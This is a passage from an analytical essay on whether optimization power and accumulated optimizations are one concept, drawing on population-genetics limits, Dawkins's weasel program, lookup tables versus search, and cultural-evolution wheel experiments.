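where *ψ* is the probability of a result with selection and *φ* its probability without. This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it also covers cases in which selection only makes some results a little more likely.

In one generation, *D* can increase by at most *kNC* bits. *N* is the size of the population, *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents, and *C* measures how much fitness varies. *C* is 0 if everyone has the same fitness, and 1 if half the population has all the offspring, in equal numbers. When *C* is 1, the limit for an asexual population of 10,000 is 10,000 bits per generation, while the limit in the earlier work was about one.

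The earlier limits were so strict because they came from models that left out chance, which in effect describe strong selection. Take a population of 100 in which a single individual carries a useful variant. Without selection, the variant has a 1 percent chance of taking over. Selection could guarantee its success by letting only that individual reproduce, but this gains log2(100), or about 6.6 bits, for 6.6 units of *C*, which is only one bit per unit. Weak selection raises any one variant's chances much less, but can gain up to *N* bits per unit of *C*.

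Much of the effect of strong selection is on the path a population takes rather than on its final state. Strong selection makes a variant spread at a speed that would be very unlikely by chance, but no record of that speed remains once the variant has taken over. Hledík and colleagues show that the initial information plus the total control selection exerts equals exactly the final information plus selection's effect on the path. The gain in information can therefore never exceed the control exerted, but it can easily be smaller.

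For example, they calculate that a sexual population of 10,000 with *C* at 0.03 could in theory acquire information equal to a tenth of the human genome in about a million generations, or 600 bits per generation, some 2,000 times Kimura's rate. They doubt that this happened, since some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

### The work of standing still

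Even under a stable ordering, a stock of genetic improvements decays unless selection keeps removing harmful mutations, which make up most of the mutations that matter. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, each of which had a good and a bad variant. At first about half the variants were good. Selection raised that share until new mutations canceled any further gains, and it was then maintaining 88 bits. Selection kept acting in every generation after that, but only to hold the total steady, so one couldn't tell from the size of the stock alone that it was still acting.

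In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky tried to calculate how much genetic information selection could maintain. He argued that removing one harmful mutation takes one death on average, however mild the harm, because a milder mutation spreads to more individuals before it kills one. With one bit of selection per generation and one copying error per 100 million DNA letters, mammals could maintain at most about 100 million meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes. Evolution would have reached this limit long ago and since then would have replaced old complexity with new instead of adding to the total.

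Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the argument, and it didn't give the expected result. Wei Dai, who rewrote the program, reported that the amount of information that selection could support grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate would quadruple the amount. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure, but not the broader view that most selection goes into maintenance.

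The later theory explains the surprise. Hledík and colleagues find that weak selection can maintain about

*N* / [*μ*(1 + 4*Nμ*)]

bits per unit of cost, where *μ* is the mutation rate. When *Nμ* is large, this is close to 1/(4*μ*²), which is Wei Dai's inverse square. Under strong selection the figure is only about 0.69/*μ*, so halving the mutation rate merely doubles the stock, as Yudkowsky had assumed. Species that never mix genes also face a ceiling that varies with 1/*μ*, however much selection they undergo.

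If the errors come too fast, the stock shrinks. Glasenapp and Gatenby mention two ways this can happen. In "Muller's ratchet", harmful mutations build up and gradually reduce fitness, while in an "error catastrophe" the genetic information becomes impossible to recover. Larger stocks need more accurate copying, and *Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems* (2026) describes a long-recognized pattern in which organisms with larger coding genomes have lower mutation rates.

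The work needed to maintain accumulated improvements need not reflect the work it took to build them. Yudkowsky gave the example of an accidentally duplicated gene whose two copies come to do different jobs. The duplication adds a long stretch of useful DNA in one step, but every meaningful letter in it is then exposed to copying errors.

### Records passed through time

Books, tools and habits also pass through many hands, and one might hope that a record could gain optimization simply by being in use for a long time. In 2022 John Wentworth proved an inequality that rules this out under certain conditions. Imagine an optimizer whose actions affect something nearby, which affects something farther away, and so on along a chain. At each link, compare the probabilities of the possible states when the optimizer is at work with their probabilities in some reference case, such as random action.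 The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two gives the bits of optimization at that link. Wentworth showed that

*D*(*M*ᵢ₊₁) ≤ *D*(*M*ᵢ)

where *M*ᵢ is one link and *M*ᵢ₊₁ is the next. The proof calculates the divergence for both links together in two ways. Counting from the nearer link, it is *D*(*M*ᵢ) plus any difference in how the first link affects the second. That difference is zero, because only the optimizer changes between the two cases. Counting from the farther link, it is *D*(*M*ᵢ₊₁) plus a remainder that can't be negative. The farther link therefore can't have more bits than the nearer one.

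The links can be moments in time, so the inequality also applies to records. Suppose someone writes down which of two equally likely answers is right, recording one bit of information, and each copyist has a 10 percent chance of copying the answer wrongly. The first copy retains about 0.53 bits, and a copy of that copy about 0.32. Making three copies of the original and trusting the majority would retain about 0.82 bits. Redundancy slows the loss but can't add information beyond the original bit. Kimura suggested that repetition within genes might help to store genetic information in this way.

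But the inequality doesn't forbid accumulation, because it assumes that no further optimization enters along the chain. Hledík and colleagues' limit has an extra term for what selection does in each generation:

*D*(*X*ₜ₊₁) ≤ *D*(*X*ₜ) + *D*(*X*ₜ₊₁ | *X*ₜ)

Here *X*ₜ is the state of the population in generation *t*, and the last term is the control that selection exerts between one generation and the next. If selection stops, that term is zero and Wentworth's inequality remains. While selection continues, the information can grow. Similarly, a textbook can improve over ten editions only if somebody revises it, because reprinting preserves at most what is already there.

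Whether an editor's work counts as new optimization depends on the reference case. If the question is how much the first author contributed, the reference could be a random first draft that goes to the same editor. The editor's methods are then the same in both cases, and the author's bits of optimization can only decrease, however good the book becomes. If the reference has neither author nor editor, the editor's work can add bits.

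The inequality also doesn't measure how useful a record is. A tide table copied without error keeps all its bits after the harbor silts up, but it no longer helps anyone bring in a ship.

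## The case for one concept: small steps add up to the whole

If a process reaches a series of better and better outcomes, the gains in bits at each step add up exactly to the score of the last outcome. This holds for any process, as long as the ordering and the baseline stay fixed. It is the best reason to think that optimization power and accumulated optimizations are the same thing.

### Why the bits add up

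Let *A*₁ be the event that an unoptimized draw does at least as well as the first outcome, *A*₂ the event that it does at least as well as the second, and so on up to *A*ₙ. Anything as good as the third outcome is also as good as the second, so each event includes the next. The chain rule for conditional probability then gives

*P*(*A*ₙ) = *P*(*A*₁) × *P*(*A*₂ | *A*₁) × … × *P*(*A*ₙ | *A*ₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Taking the base-2 logarithm of one over each side turns the product into a sum:

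log2(1/*P*(*A*ₙ)) = log2(1/*P*(*A*₁)) + log2(1/*P*(*A*₂ | *A*₁)) + … + log2(1/*P*(*A*ₙ | *A*ₙ₋₁))

The left side is the score of the last outcome. Each term on the right is the gain from one step. That gain measures how unlikely a draw would be to reach the next outcome if we already knew it was at least as good as the previous one.

In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), Alex Altair ranks the results of three coin flips by the number of heads. Of the eight possible results, seven have at least one head, four have at least two, and one has three. One, two and three heads therefore score about 0.19, 1 and 3 bits, so the first head adds 0.19 bits, the second 0.81 and the third 2. The first adds so little because most random results include a head.

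Altair calls the difference between two scores "relative optimization". It is positive for a move up the ordering, negative for a move down and zero for no movement. He compares it to voltage, which has meaning only as a difference between two points. He adds in a footnote that this arithmetic works only if both scores use the same probability distribution.

Mathematicians have used the same identity since the 1950s to estimate the chances of rare events. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) describes the method. One estimates how often a system gets part of the way to a failure, then how often it continues from there, and multiplies the results, rather than simulating the system until a one-in-a-million failure happens. Each stage is much more likely than the whole sequence, which is also why it helps an optimizer to keep what it has already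 achieved.

### Dawkins's program

Richard Dawkins's letter-matching program, from *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), is a convenient test because we can calculate every score. The target, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL", has 28 characters, and each can be any of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27^28 possible strings, or about 10^40. Reaching the target scores 28 × log2(27), or about 133.1 bits.

The program starts with a random string, makes copies with occasional errors, keeps the copy closest to the target, and repeats. In the first run Dawkins reported, it reached the target in 43 generations. A machine typing ten million random strings per second since the beginning of the universe would have tried fewer than 10^25.

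Dawkins printed the string at several points in that run. If we rank strings by how many characters are correct, their scores are:

| Generation | Correct characters | Score in bits | Gain since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 11 | 28.8 | 25.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 73.9 | 45.1 |
| 30 | 24 | 100.0 | 26.1 |
| 40 | 27 | 123.6 | 23.6 |
| 43 | 28 | 133.1 | 9.5 |

The gains necessarily add up to the total, but they differ greatly in size. The first correct character adds only about 0.6 bits, since 65 percent of random strings have at least one, while the last adds about 9.5. A string with exactly one mistake can have it in any of 28 places, with 26 possible wrong characters in each, so there are 728 such strings. Adding the target makes 729, and log2(729) is about 9.5. The first 14 correct characters add 42 bits in total, and the last 14 add 91. Counting improvements is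 therefore a poor way to measure how much optimization has accumulated, even when all the improvements look alike.

The values of the steps also depend on the ordering. Suppose we rank strings by how many characters are correct before the first mistake, reading from the left. Each additional correct character is then worth log2(27), or about 4.75 bits. The total is still 133.1 bits, because both orderings put the target alone at the top.

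### An argument without an owner

Nobody appears to have published the claim that optimization power simply is accumulated optimizations. But someone who accepts the measure in bits could argue for it as follows:

1. We know a system's optimization power only by its results.
2. We can divide every result into steps whose bits add up to the bits of the whole.
3. Two things that always have the same measure are the same thing.

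If all three premises are true, "a powerful optimizer" and "a long run of improvements" describe the same thing. An inventor would differ from natural selection in speed and materials, but would not have an additional quality called power.

Sudden insight may also be made of small steps, though it seems to be a counterexample. An engineer who is stuck for a week and then sees the whole solution in a second may have first considered and dropped many half-formed ideas, most of them unconsciously. If each elimination halves the number of remaining candidates, 20 eliminations are enough to pick one out of a million.

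Yudkowsky's reply to Toby in the comments under *Measuring Optimization Power* fits this account. He wrote that Toby's mind had invented the short program for printing identical bits "without apparent effort". In the essay itself, he adds that a solution people find obvious might be very hard for a chimpanzee or a snail to find.

This shows that mental work can go unnoticed, but not that it comes in small steps or that each step improves something. Someone can eliminate possibilities without improving the outcome. For example, a person who has tried 500 of a lock's 1,000 settings without success has eliminated half of them, which is one bit out of about ten, but the lock is still shut. If all that matters is whether the lock is open, the successful try contributes all ten bits.

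One could instead rank states of knowledge and count having fewer settings left to try as an improvement. The steps then add up again. I think this is the right way to save the point about insight, but the steps before the solution appears add knowledge rather than produce a series of better solutions.

### Power without results

The first premise is too strong if it means we have to watch a system perform. By 2008, researchers had developed a program that plays provably correct checkers from the standard starting position. In the same comment thread, Yudkowsky called it the most powerful possible optimizer for that task, though not necessarily the most efficient. From the proof, we know how well the program will do without watching it play.

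Another commenter imagined an extremely intelligent AI with sensors and a power source, but no internet connection, human contact or robot arm. It could think about what it would do if it could act, but it would have no effect on the outside world. Whether it also has no optimization power depends on whether we mean what it can do while disconnected or what it could do with an ordinary connection.

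Power may be something other than results, even when results are our only evidence of it. Yudkowsky suggested using part of the evidence to infer what a mind wants and another part to infer how powerful it is, then using both to predict what will happen next. Predicting future results this way would make little sense if "power" were just a name for the results so far.

The best reply is to count the results a system would achieve as well as those it has achieved. Expected gains add up just as actual gains do. If a machine's expected gain is 2 bits from the first stage of a job and 3 bits from the second, its expected gain from the whole job is 5 bits, even if success at the second stage depends on the first. So the chain rule also applies to an ability, at least when we express it as an expected score.

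But accumulated optimizations are improvements that something has already kept, so they don't include expected improvements. The arithmetic still works under this reply, but the conclusion changes, because power would then equal the improvements a system can be expected to accumulate rather than those it has already accumulated.

### Losing ground

The second premise runs into trouble when a process loses some of its gains. Suppose Dawkins's program had reached 27 correct characters, slipped back to 26, and then recovered. Going from 26 to 27 is worth about 8.5 bits, and the program would have done it twice. Its upward steps would total 141.6 bits, although the finished sentence still scores 133.1. For any process that starts at the bottom of the ordering,

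total of the upward steps = final score + total of the downward steps

Slips like this can happen because the program chooses only among the copies and excludes the parent. If every copy contains a new mistake, even the best of them may be worse than the parent.

Selection can also take more bits than the scores show, even when no slip is visible. Dawkins didn't report how many copies the program made per generation. If it made 100, choosing one could take up to log2(100), or 6.6 bits. Over the run, that is up to 280 bits, more than twice the score of the finished sentence. Some of this selection would only have removed copies with new mistakes.

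In population genetics, too, the information gained can be smaller than the control that selection exerts. In one example from Hledík and colleagues, the information in a population rises while a useful variant spreads, and then some of it disappears once the variant has taken over or died out.

Someone who thinks the two notions are identical can answer that we should compare matching quantities. The sum of all upward and downward steps equals the net gain, and the sum of the upward steps alone equals all the improvements ever made, including those that were lost. There is an exact mathematical version of this for evolution. If populations with and without selection start out alike, the control that selection exerts in each generation adds up to the information in the population's whole history.

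This answers the arithmetical objection. But most of the frequencies that a gene passed through on its way to taking over have left no trace, so later improvements cannot build on them. To match all the work that selection did, "accumulation" would have to include a great deal that was not kept.

### When the standard changes

Adding up gains also requires every step to use the same ordering. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, found a population that failed this condition. They had kept frozen samples during a 1,000-generation experiment, so they could make later yeast compete directly with its ancestors.

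A yeast clone from generation 335 was 3.8 percent fitter than the original strain, and a clone from generation 1,000 was 1.2 percent fitter than the one from generation 335. Yet the generation 1,000 clone often lost to the original strain, depending on how common each type was at the start. If the gains had added up, it would have been about 5 percent fitter than the original.

The explanation was a virus inside the yeast. In the original strain, the virus produced a toxin that killed unprotected yeast, and it also made its host immune. By generation 335 it no longer produced the toxin but still gave immunity, and by generation 1,000 it did neither. Losing immunity didn't hurt the yeast in competition with the intermediate clone, which made no toxin, but it was a serious weakness against the original strain.

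Buskirk and colleagues then removed the virus from the original strain. The latest clone was now 4.3 percent fitter than that strain, however common the clone was at the start. These percentages measure fitness, not bits, but adding them up requires the same fixed ordering.

Someone who thinks the two are one concept can reasonably reply that no single ordering ranked every step in the yeast as an improvement, so there was no total improvement for the gains to add up to. Yudkowsky had already said in *Optimization* that a population going around in a preference cycle isn't optimizing. If we measure every step by one standard, such as fitness in competition with yeast that makes no toxin, the gains come close to adding up again.

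The yeast result is consistent with the chain rule, but we have to choose an ordering before we can say how much a lineage has accumulated, and the lineage's successive victories, though real, may not all be steps up that ordering. This may be a common problem. About half of the 142 populations the team tested had lost some or all of their ability to kill by generation 1,000, and about a tenth had lost immunity as well.

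Dawkins's program avoids the problem because its target never changes. He warned that this makes it misleading, since real selection has no distant goal and favors whatever survives and reproduces now.

### Who chooses the steps?

We can always divide a score into steps, but that doesn't mean the process went through them. If a monkey types the whole sentence correctly on its first attempt, by luck, the result scores 133.1 bits. We can still write this as 0.6 bits for one correct character, another 1.2 for a second, and so on up to 9.5 for the last, even though the monkey never had a draft with one correct character to improve.

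Methods for estimating rare events show especially clearly that the size of the steps is a free choice. *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities* (2018) describes an algorithm that runs many simulations and repeatedly replaces the one that has made the least progress. It sets thresholds as it goes so that each has the same chance of being passed. With 100 simulations, that chance is 99 percent and each step is worth about 0.0145 bits, so an event with a chance of one in a million takes about 1,375 steps. With 50 simulations, the same event would take about half as many.

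Some orderings have no intermediate steps. Altair imagines a rocket that has to bring a sample back to Earth from another planet. If all that counts is whether the sample gets home, a state where it is safely aboard the rocket ranks no higher than one where the rocket has just exploded, so all the bits are gained at the landing. One could give credit for a successful launch by also ranking states by their chance of leading to success, but that is a different ordering.

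The natural reply is to count only steps that actually happened and whose results the process kept. The second premise then becomes the historical claim that high scores come from real sequences of smaller gains. This is very plausible for large scores, because an unaided random process has no realistic chance of hitting a 133-bit target in one try. Anything that hits it must have relied on earlier selection, search or learning, or on someone who already knew the answer.

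The claim is weaker for small scores, since a single lucky guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance gains about 10 bits. Even for large scores, the claim is about how a result came about. A long chain of improvements may be needed to produce a powerful optimizer without being the same thing as its power, just as a long education may be needed to produce a surgeon's skill without being the same thing as that skill.

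### Equal numbers, different things

The argument needs the third premise to get from equal totals to a single concept. A traveler's steps add up to the distance covered, but that distance isn't the traveler's ability to walk. Likewise, pouring water into a tank is different from the water in it, even though the amount poured always equals the amount in the tank if nothing leaks.

*Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation*, by the forum writer DragonGod, draws a similar distinction for optimization measured in bits. DragonGod argues that the bits between a starting point and a result measure what physicists call work (force times distance). Power would then be a rate, as in Dovetail's usage. One could also calculate bits per joule or per computer operation.

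Dawkins first wrote his program in BASIC, and it took about half an hour to run. When he rewrote it in Pascal, it took 11 seconds. Both versions gained about 133 bits, but the first gained roughly 0.07 bits per second and the second roughly 12.

Altair also cautioned, in a reply to Garrett Baker under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, that the bits measure how much optimization is happening but don't define optimization. Similarly, an object has a length, but "a thing that has length" doesn't define an object. Another commenter imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but the first scores vastly more bits because the measure depends only on the result, not on how it was achieved.

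*What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) similarly objects that a definition based only on shifts in probability does not substantively explain how a process comes to have power. Two processes could produce the same shift by entirely different means.

The word "always" is also a problem, because the identity claim concerns improvements held by the optimizer, while the chain rule concerns improvements in its results. The two can have very different scores. For example, the output of Toby's program scores almost ten million bits. But if the program is 200 bits long, a random 200-bit string has at least a 1-in-2^200 chance of being a program that does the job, so the program scores at most 200 bits.

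The defender could instead use the baseline Tim Tyler suggested, a Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to outputs that short programs can produce. Ten million identical bits would then score no more than about the length of a short program that prints them, and the gap would nearly disappear. But a short program that plays perfect chess by searching every line of play would also get a low score, no matter how much computing the search required. Most people would want a measure of power to score that program higher.

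A defender might still point out that two quantities with equal measurements have sometimes turned out to be the same. Physicists distinguished the mass that resists a push from the mass that responds to gravity, and always found them equal. Einstein used this equality to build a theory in which they are the same. Perhaps optimization power and the accumulation of optimizations will also turn out to be one concept.

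But the equality of inertial and gravitational mass was an empirical discovery, whereas the chain rule is true by mathematics alone. The rule holds for the lucky monkey as well as for Dawkins's program, so it can't be used to determine what produced either result. To support identity, the defender needs to show empirically that actual systems never differ in power without also differing in the improvements they hold, a claim that a single clear exception would refute.

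## The case for two concepts: each can occur without the other

Two systems with equal stocks of accumulated optimizations but unequal optimization power would show that the two are not identical. So would two systems with equal power but unequal stocks. Examples of both kinds would also show that neither quantity determines the other.

A fair comparison measures power and stock for the same system, at the same time and over the same range of tasks. Some of the most tempting examples don't do this, and when examined closely they suggest that power and stock rise and fall together.

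### A car that steers nothing

The Toyota Corolla is the simplest case of a large stock of optimizations with hardly any optimization power. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky calls it "optimized" but doesn't mean this as praise, since the same could be said of the Hillman Minx, an old British family car. Someone who sawed boards into random shapes and nailed them together by coin flips would not end up with even a wooden wagon. *Measuring Optimization Power* explains that people attach little value to a car for its own sake, so "optimized" refers to how well the car serves other things they want.

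A car can contain accumulated optimizations without doing anything. A Corolla in a garage with its engine off doesn't move outcomes up any preference ranking, and if a tree falls across the driveway, the car does nothing to get around it.

Yudkowsky also imagines finding alien machinery in space. Its cables carry large currents and are flexible, high-temperature superconductors. Anyone who examined them could infer that powerful optimization processes had produced them, without learning what the aliens wanted the electricity for. The cables would still embody the results of the aliens' work even if the aliens had died out long ago and nothing at the site was steering anything.

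A running Corolla does steer a few things. Its thermostat keeps the engine near a set temperature, and cruise control holds its speed on a hill. These parts have some optimization power, but it doesn't match the stock of optimizations in the rest of the car. A car door probably embodies more design work than a cheap wall thermostat, but it has less power because it doesn't correct anything.

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, suggests in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that one could invent a measure of "control power" that would give very low ratings to highly optimized but inanimate objects, such as bottle caps, and high ratings to things that work like thermostats.

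The improvements can exist without steering anything even if, as a defender of identity might answer, the car is only a product and the improvements themselves are in Toyota's drawings. Drawings in a locked cabinet don't steer anything either.

### A solver that keeps nothing

The machine that solves a simplified Rubik's cube is only a partial example of the opposite combination, power without a stock. It has power but accumulates nothing of its own, since it keeps nothing from one run to the next and solves the thousandth puzzle exactly as it solved the first. It still has a stock, because its design embodies what its makers knew.

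A stronger test keeps the design fixed and changes something else. Suppose a machine has to open a lock with 1,000 settings, only one of which works. It picks settings at random, doesn't remember which ones it has tried, and stops if the lock opens. Success scores about 10 bits, and failure scores nothing. The machine's expected score depends on how many guesses it has time for:

| Guesses | Chance of opening the lock | Expected score |
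|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 bits |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.9 bits |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.3 bits |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 9.9 bits |

The machine starts with the same stock in every row, and it can't build on failed guesses because it doesn't store them. The rows differ only in time, which is not an improvement that anyone made and kept.

Any figure for the machine's power has to assume some time limit, as with exhaustive search. This weakens the possible reply that extra guesses give the machine more opportunity rather than more power.

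More sophisticated searchers show the same pattern. A chess program can plan by building a tree of possible moves from the current position. With more time, it can search deeper and usually finds better moves, even though its programmers have added nothing to it.

A stock of optimizations can also grow while optimization power stays the same. The provably correct checkers program already plays as well as possible. If it is given a library of a million expert games, it will hold more accumulated knowledge about checkers but play no better.

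### The junkyard and the password

Other well-known examples are less helpful. Will, who compared building a vehicle from a junkyard with building one on a desert island, also argued that a person with the same genes would hit very different targets growing up in the early 1900s than growing up today, because of what other people had discovered and not the person's own ability. Another commenter, Ben Jones, asked whether anyone could standardize such comparisons, and whether building a wagon in 1850 takes better optimization processes than building a car in 1950, more of them, or neither.

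These examples make it hard to treat power as a property of a person alone, but they don't show that power and stock can occur separately. On the island, the builder loses stock and power together, as the identity view predicts. The builder's ability without the junkyard stays the same, but so does the stock in the builder's head.

The village idiot who learns the password to a fortune looks like a better case, because a tiny addition to the stock of optimizations brings a huge gain in power. A password of eight random lowercase letters contains about 38 bits, while the houses, machines and films that the money can buy might score millions of bits. The commenter who invented the example attributed the idiot's new power to actions that the idiot can now think of and Einstein can't, most of which start with logging in to the account.

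But money gives access to other people's improvements. Robin Hanson asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth, since wealth also lets people achieve unlikely goals. Someone answered that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, because a person can buy an iPhone instead of designing one. On this view, the idiot has gained access to a vast stock of improvements, and the idiot's power has grown along with it.

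This answer makes the identity defender's definition of the stock circular. The phones and the factories existed before the idiot learned the password, so learning it added only 38 bits to the world's stock. It also changed which part of the stock the idiot can use. To make stock and power match, the defender has to count only the improvements that a system can use to get what it wants. But the ability to get what one wants is optimization power, so the stock is now defined in terms of the idea it was supposed to explain.

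### A table of stored answers

The hardest case involves two chess programs that play identical moves. The first searches through possible continuations and picks the best move it finds. The second looks up the position in a table, which was made by running the first program on every position and recording its choices. Chess programs already use such tables for endgames with few pieces. The second program wins whenever the first would, but it doesn't seem to be working anything out. It may be unclear whether it has optimization power itself or only stores the results of the first program's.

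The AI researcher Beren Millidge has a pair of terms for this contrast. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a direct optimizer works out its answer when it meets a situation. For a situation *x*, it looks for

the action *a* with the highest value of *R*(*x*, *a*)

where *R* says how good an action would be. An amortized optimizer doesn't carry out this search. It computes

*a* = *f*(*x*)

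where *f* is a function that earlier training fitted to a large set of solved examples. A lookup table is the crudest function of this kind, because it stores every answer separately. A trained neural network can also respond to situations that weren't among the examples.

The word "amortized" refers to spreading initial work over many uses. Suppose a search takes 100 seconds per position, while filling a table takes a million seconds and each lookup takes one. After about 10,100 positions, the table has taken less total time than searching would have. With unlimited computing, a direct optimizer finds the best answer, while an amortized one finds the best estimate that its examples allow.

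Millidge writes that, for systems that learn from rewards in this way, "all the optimization occurred during training". Afterwards, they repeat and extend the behavior that earned rewards. By this standard, the table exerts no optimization power during a game, because all the optimizing happened when somebody filled it in.

#### Deep Blue and its programmers

Yudkowsky's remarks on Deep Blue point the other way. Deep Blue's programmers could win as many games as they liked by pressing a button, but he held that the machine exerted power whenever it ran, however little effort that took them. He judged it a more powerful optimizer than Kasparov. He thought the programmers' work was more like natural selection's, and he suggested counting the economy that built the hardware as part of that work.

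Will asked whether someone who creates a powerful AI is as powerful an optimization process as the AI. If we treat chess the way Yudkowsky did, the answer is no. Deep Blue's programmers built a machine that beat Kasparov but couldn't beat him themselves, and the machine couldn't have built another Deep Blue.

The table meets Yudkowsky's requirement that an optimization process reach the same goal from many starting points, because it has a reply to every legal move by the opponent that keeps it heading toward that goal. This requirement is more useful here than the example of Deep Blue, which searched while it played and so doesn't settle whether a table is an optimization process. Yudkowsky also thought it irrelevant that the perfect checkers program was deterministic, so a mechanical procedure can qualify.

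#### Selecting and controlling

Demski's distinction helps explain why the table seems both powerful and empty. Yudkowsky's measure depends on a space of possibilities, and *Selection vs Control* points out that "space of possibilities" can mean two things. In selection, a process can produce any of the options, find out how good it is and try again, and only the final choice matters. An algorithm that tries many settings for a neural network works like this.

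In control, a process takes only one path. A heat-seeking missile can't fly ten routes and keep the best, and every turn it makes affects where it can go next. Its target is small only compared with the routes it might have flown. Someone has to decide which other routes were possible, which makes the missile's score more subjective.

A chess program is a controller in its game against an opponent, since it can't take back a move, and it contains a selector, since it considers many moves before it plays one. The table plays the same game and, seen from outside, is an equally good controller, but it doesn't select anything because somebody finished the selecting beforehand.

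Demski came to suspect that selection and control might be two ways of analyzing a system rather than two kinds of system, though he said he was still somewhat confused. But if optimization power is the capacity to steer outcomes, control is the relevant standard, and the table has power over every position it covers, even though that power came from someone else's search. Similarly, a person who learned the multiplication table at school can multiply seven by eight, even though someone else worked out the answer.

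#### Equal moves, unequal stocks

The searcher has the same power over these positions as the table but a much smaller stock of optimizations, which is a problem for the view that the two concepts are the same. The table alone seems to favor that view, because its power consists entirely of its stored answers.

For example, suppose a game has a million positions, each with eight possible moves and only one best move. Each stored answer is worth 3 bits, so the table holds 3 million bits. The searching program might take up only 10,000 bits.

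The defender can object that the table contains hardly more information than the program, since a short program produced every entry. If we measure a stock by the shortest program that would generate it, the two stocks are nearly equal. But their power still differs when time is short. If a search takes an hour and the players have one minute per move, the table plays perfectly and the searcher doesn't. If we instead count each stored answer separately, the stocks are unequal, yet the two have equal power when there is time to search.

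The searcher and the table would differ even more if the rules changed so that knights moved like bishops. A searcher given the new rules could look for good moves at once, while the table would still list the best moves of the old game. Over this wider range of tasks, the searcher has more optimization power even though it contains fewer accumulated optimizations.

Most real systems combine stored answers with search. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* describes how AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go players, used trained networks to suggest promising moves and then searched among them. People rely mostly on habit when a task is familiar or their attention is divided, and they can plan when a task is new and they have the energy. Training can also produce a network that searches internally, if searching is the best way to get the right answers. So we can't tell whether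 a system works more like the table or the searcher just from knowing that it learned from examples.

People can also easily overlook how much work went into a stored answer. The forum post *Optimisation*, subtitled "Selective versus Predictive", distinguishes behavior that a system chooses by predicting its results from behavior that some process has selected because it works. Bacteria evolve resistance to an antibiotic through selection, and a hacker uses prediction to work out how to break into a secure system. Someone who sees no computation in the bacteria may underrate the search behind their resistance. The post similarly recommends estimating how much optimization has probably gone into a tradition that nobody can justify before scrapping it.

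Some readers of the post doubted that the line is sharp. One suggested that predicting is a kind of selection inside the mind, where we consider several hypotheses and keep the one that fits best. The example of the table doesn't depend on a sharp line, because we can stipulate that all the table's searching is over.

### Faster wheels without better understanding

If a tradition can embody more than its followers understand, a stock of optimizations might grow while the people who add to it become no more capable. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested something close to this in an experiment published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019. They asked French university students to make a wheel roll faster down a one-meter track, according to Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*.

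The wheel had four spokes with a movable weight on each. The students worked in 14 chains of five, and each had five attempts. Everyone after the first person in a chain could see the previous student's last two arrangements and how fast the wheel had rolled with each. Each weight could be in any of 12 positions, so there were 12^4 = 20,736 possible arrangements. Finding the fastest one would score about 14.3 bits.

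The average speed rose from 123.6 meters per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, closing nearly three-quarters of the gap to the maximum of about 154.

After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. In five pairs, the wheels differed in how far the weights were from the axle, which affects how hard a wheel is to spin. In the other five, they differed in their center of mass, which affects how quickly a wheel gets going. Students late in a chain did no better on this test than those at the start, and Derex said they "had no clue about why it works".

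In another 14 chains, the students could also write down a theory for the next person. This barely improved their understanding, partly because many of the theories covered only one of the two factors. According to Derex, people who inherited a partly correct theory improved the wheel in one respect and then stopped looking for other improvements.

Critics have questioned both the test and the conclusion. Olivier Morin, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that an imperfect understanding is still an understanding. The students avoided arrangements that would make both acceleration and speed worse, so they were not tinkering at random. Derex and colleagues accept that intelligence plays some role, but Robert Boyd, one of the team, still thought the evidence favored culture. He pointed to an earlier experiment in which people built virtual totem poles and the advantage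 of learning from others grew as the task became more complicated.

In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon identified a more specific problem with the original test. Each question offered three answers: one wheel, the other wheel, or "no difference", which was always wrong. Students who assumed that each answer would be correct equally often might have chosen "no difference" about a third of the time. The Lyon group built its own wheel, wrote two new 24-question tests without that option, and added a comparison group who never worked with the wheel. In this version of the experiment, understanding improved along with speed.

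A third version, in Gothenburg, complicates both results. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, tested 90 people in 18 chains. They kept the test's original ten pairs but removed the "no difference" option. The wheels again became faster, but test scores rose only slightly and showed no relation to wheel speed.

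They also graded participants' written theories from 0 to 4. The theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. In the fifth generation the theories got worse, probably because the participants knew that nobody would read them. Högberg and colleagues concluded that comparing pictures of wheels was a flawed test because building wheels trains people in something else.

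So the claim that wheels can improve without any gain in understanding rests on a doubtful test, though the rise in speed appeared in all three versions. A better test of understanding would still leave another problem, because understanding is not the same as optimization power. Later students, who could see the arrangements they had inherited, built faster wheels than the first students did. If we include those arrangements in what a student can use, optimization power grew with the stock of optimizations.

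A cleaner experiment would give the last student in each chain an unfamiliar device and no inherited results, and compare their progress with the first students' progress. If the last students did no better, the chain would have accumulated improvements to the wheel without making its members better at improving things in general.

The dispute is also about how much people could achieve without inheriting anything. Derex and Boyd, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, grant that people reason in complex ways. But they say Osiurak and his coauthor Emanuelle Reynaud neglect how much time and energy it would take to acquire skills without the abilities that let people learn from one another. Even a very good reasoner might run out of time before working out how to make a bow from scratch. This supports the idea that great achievements need both reasoning and inheritance,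 which is compatible with the two being different things.

### Moving the boundary

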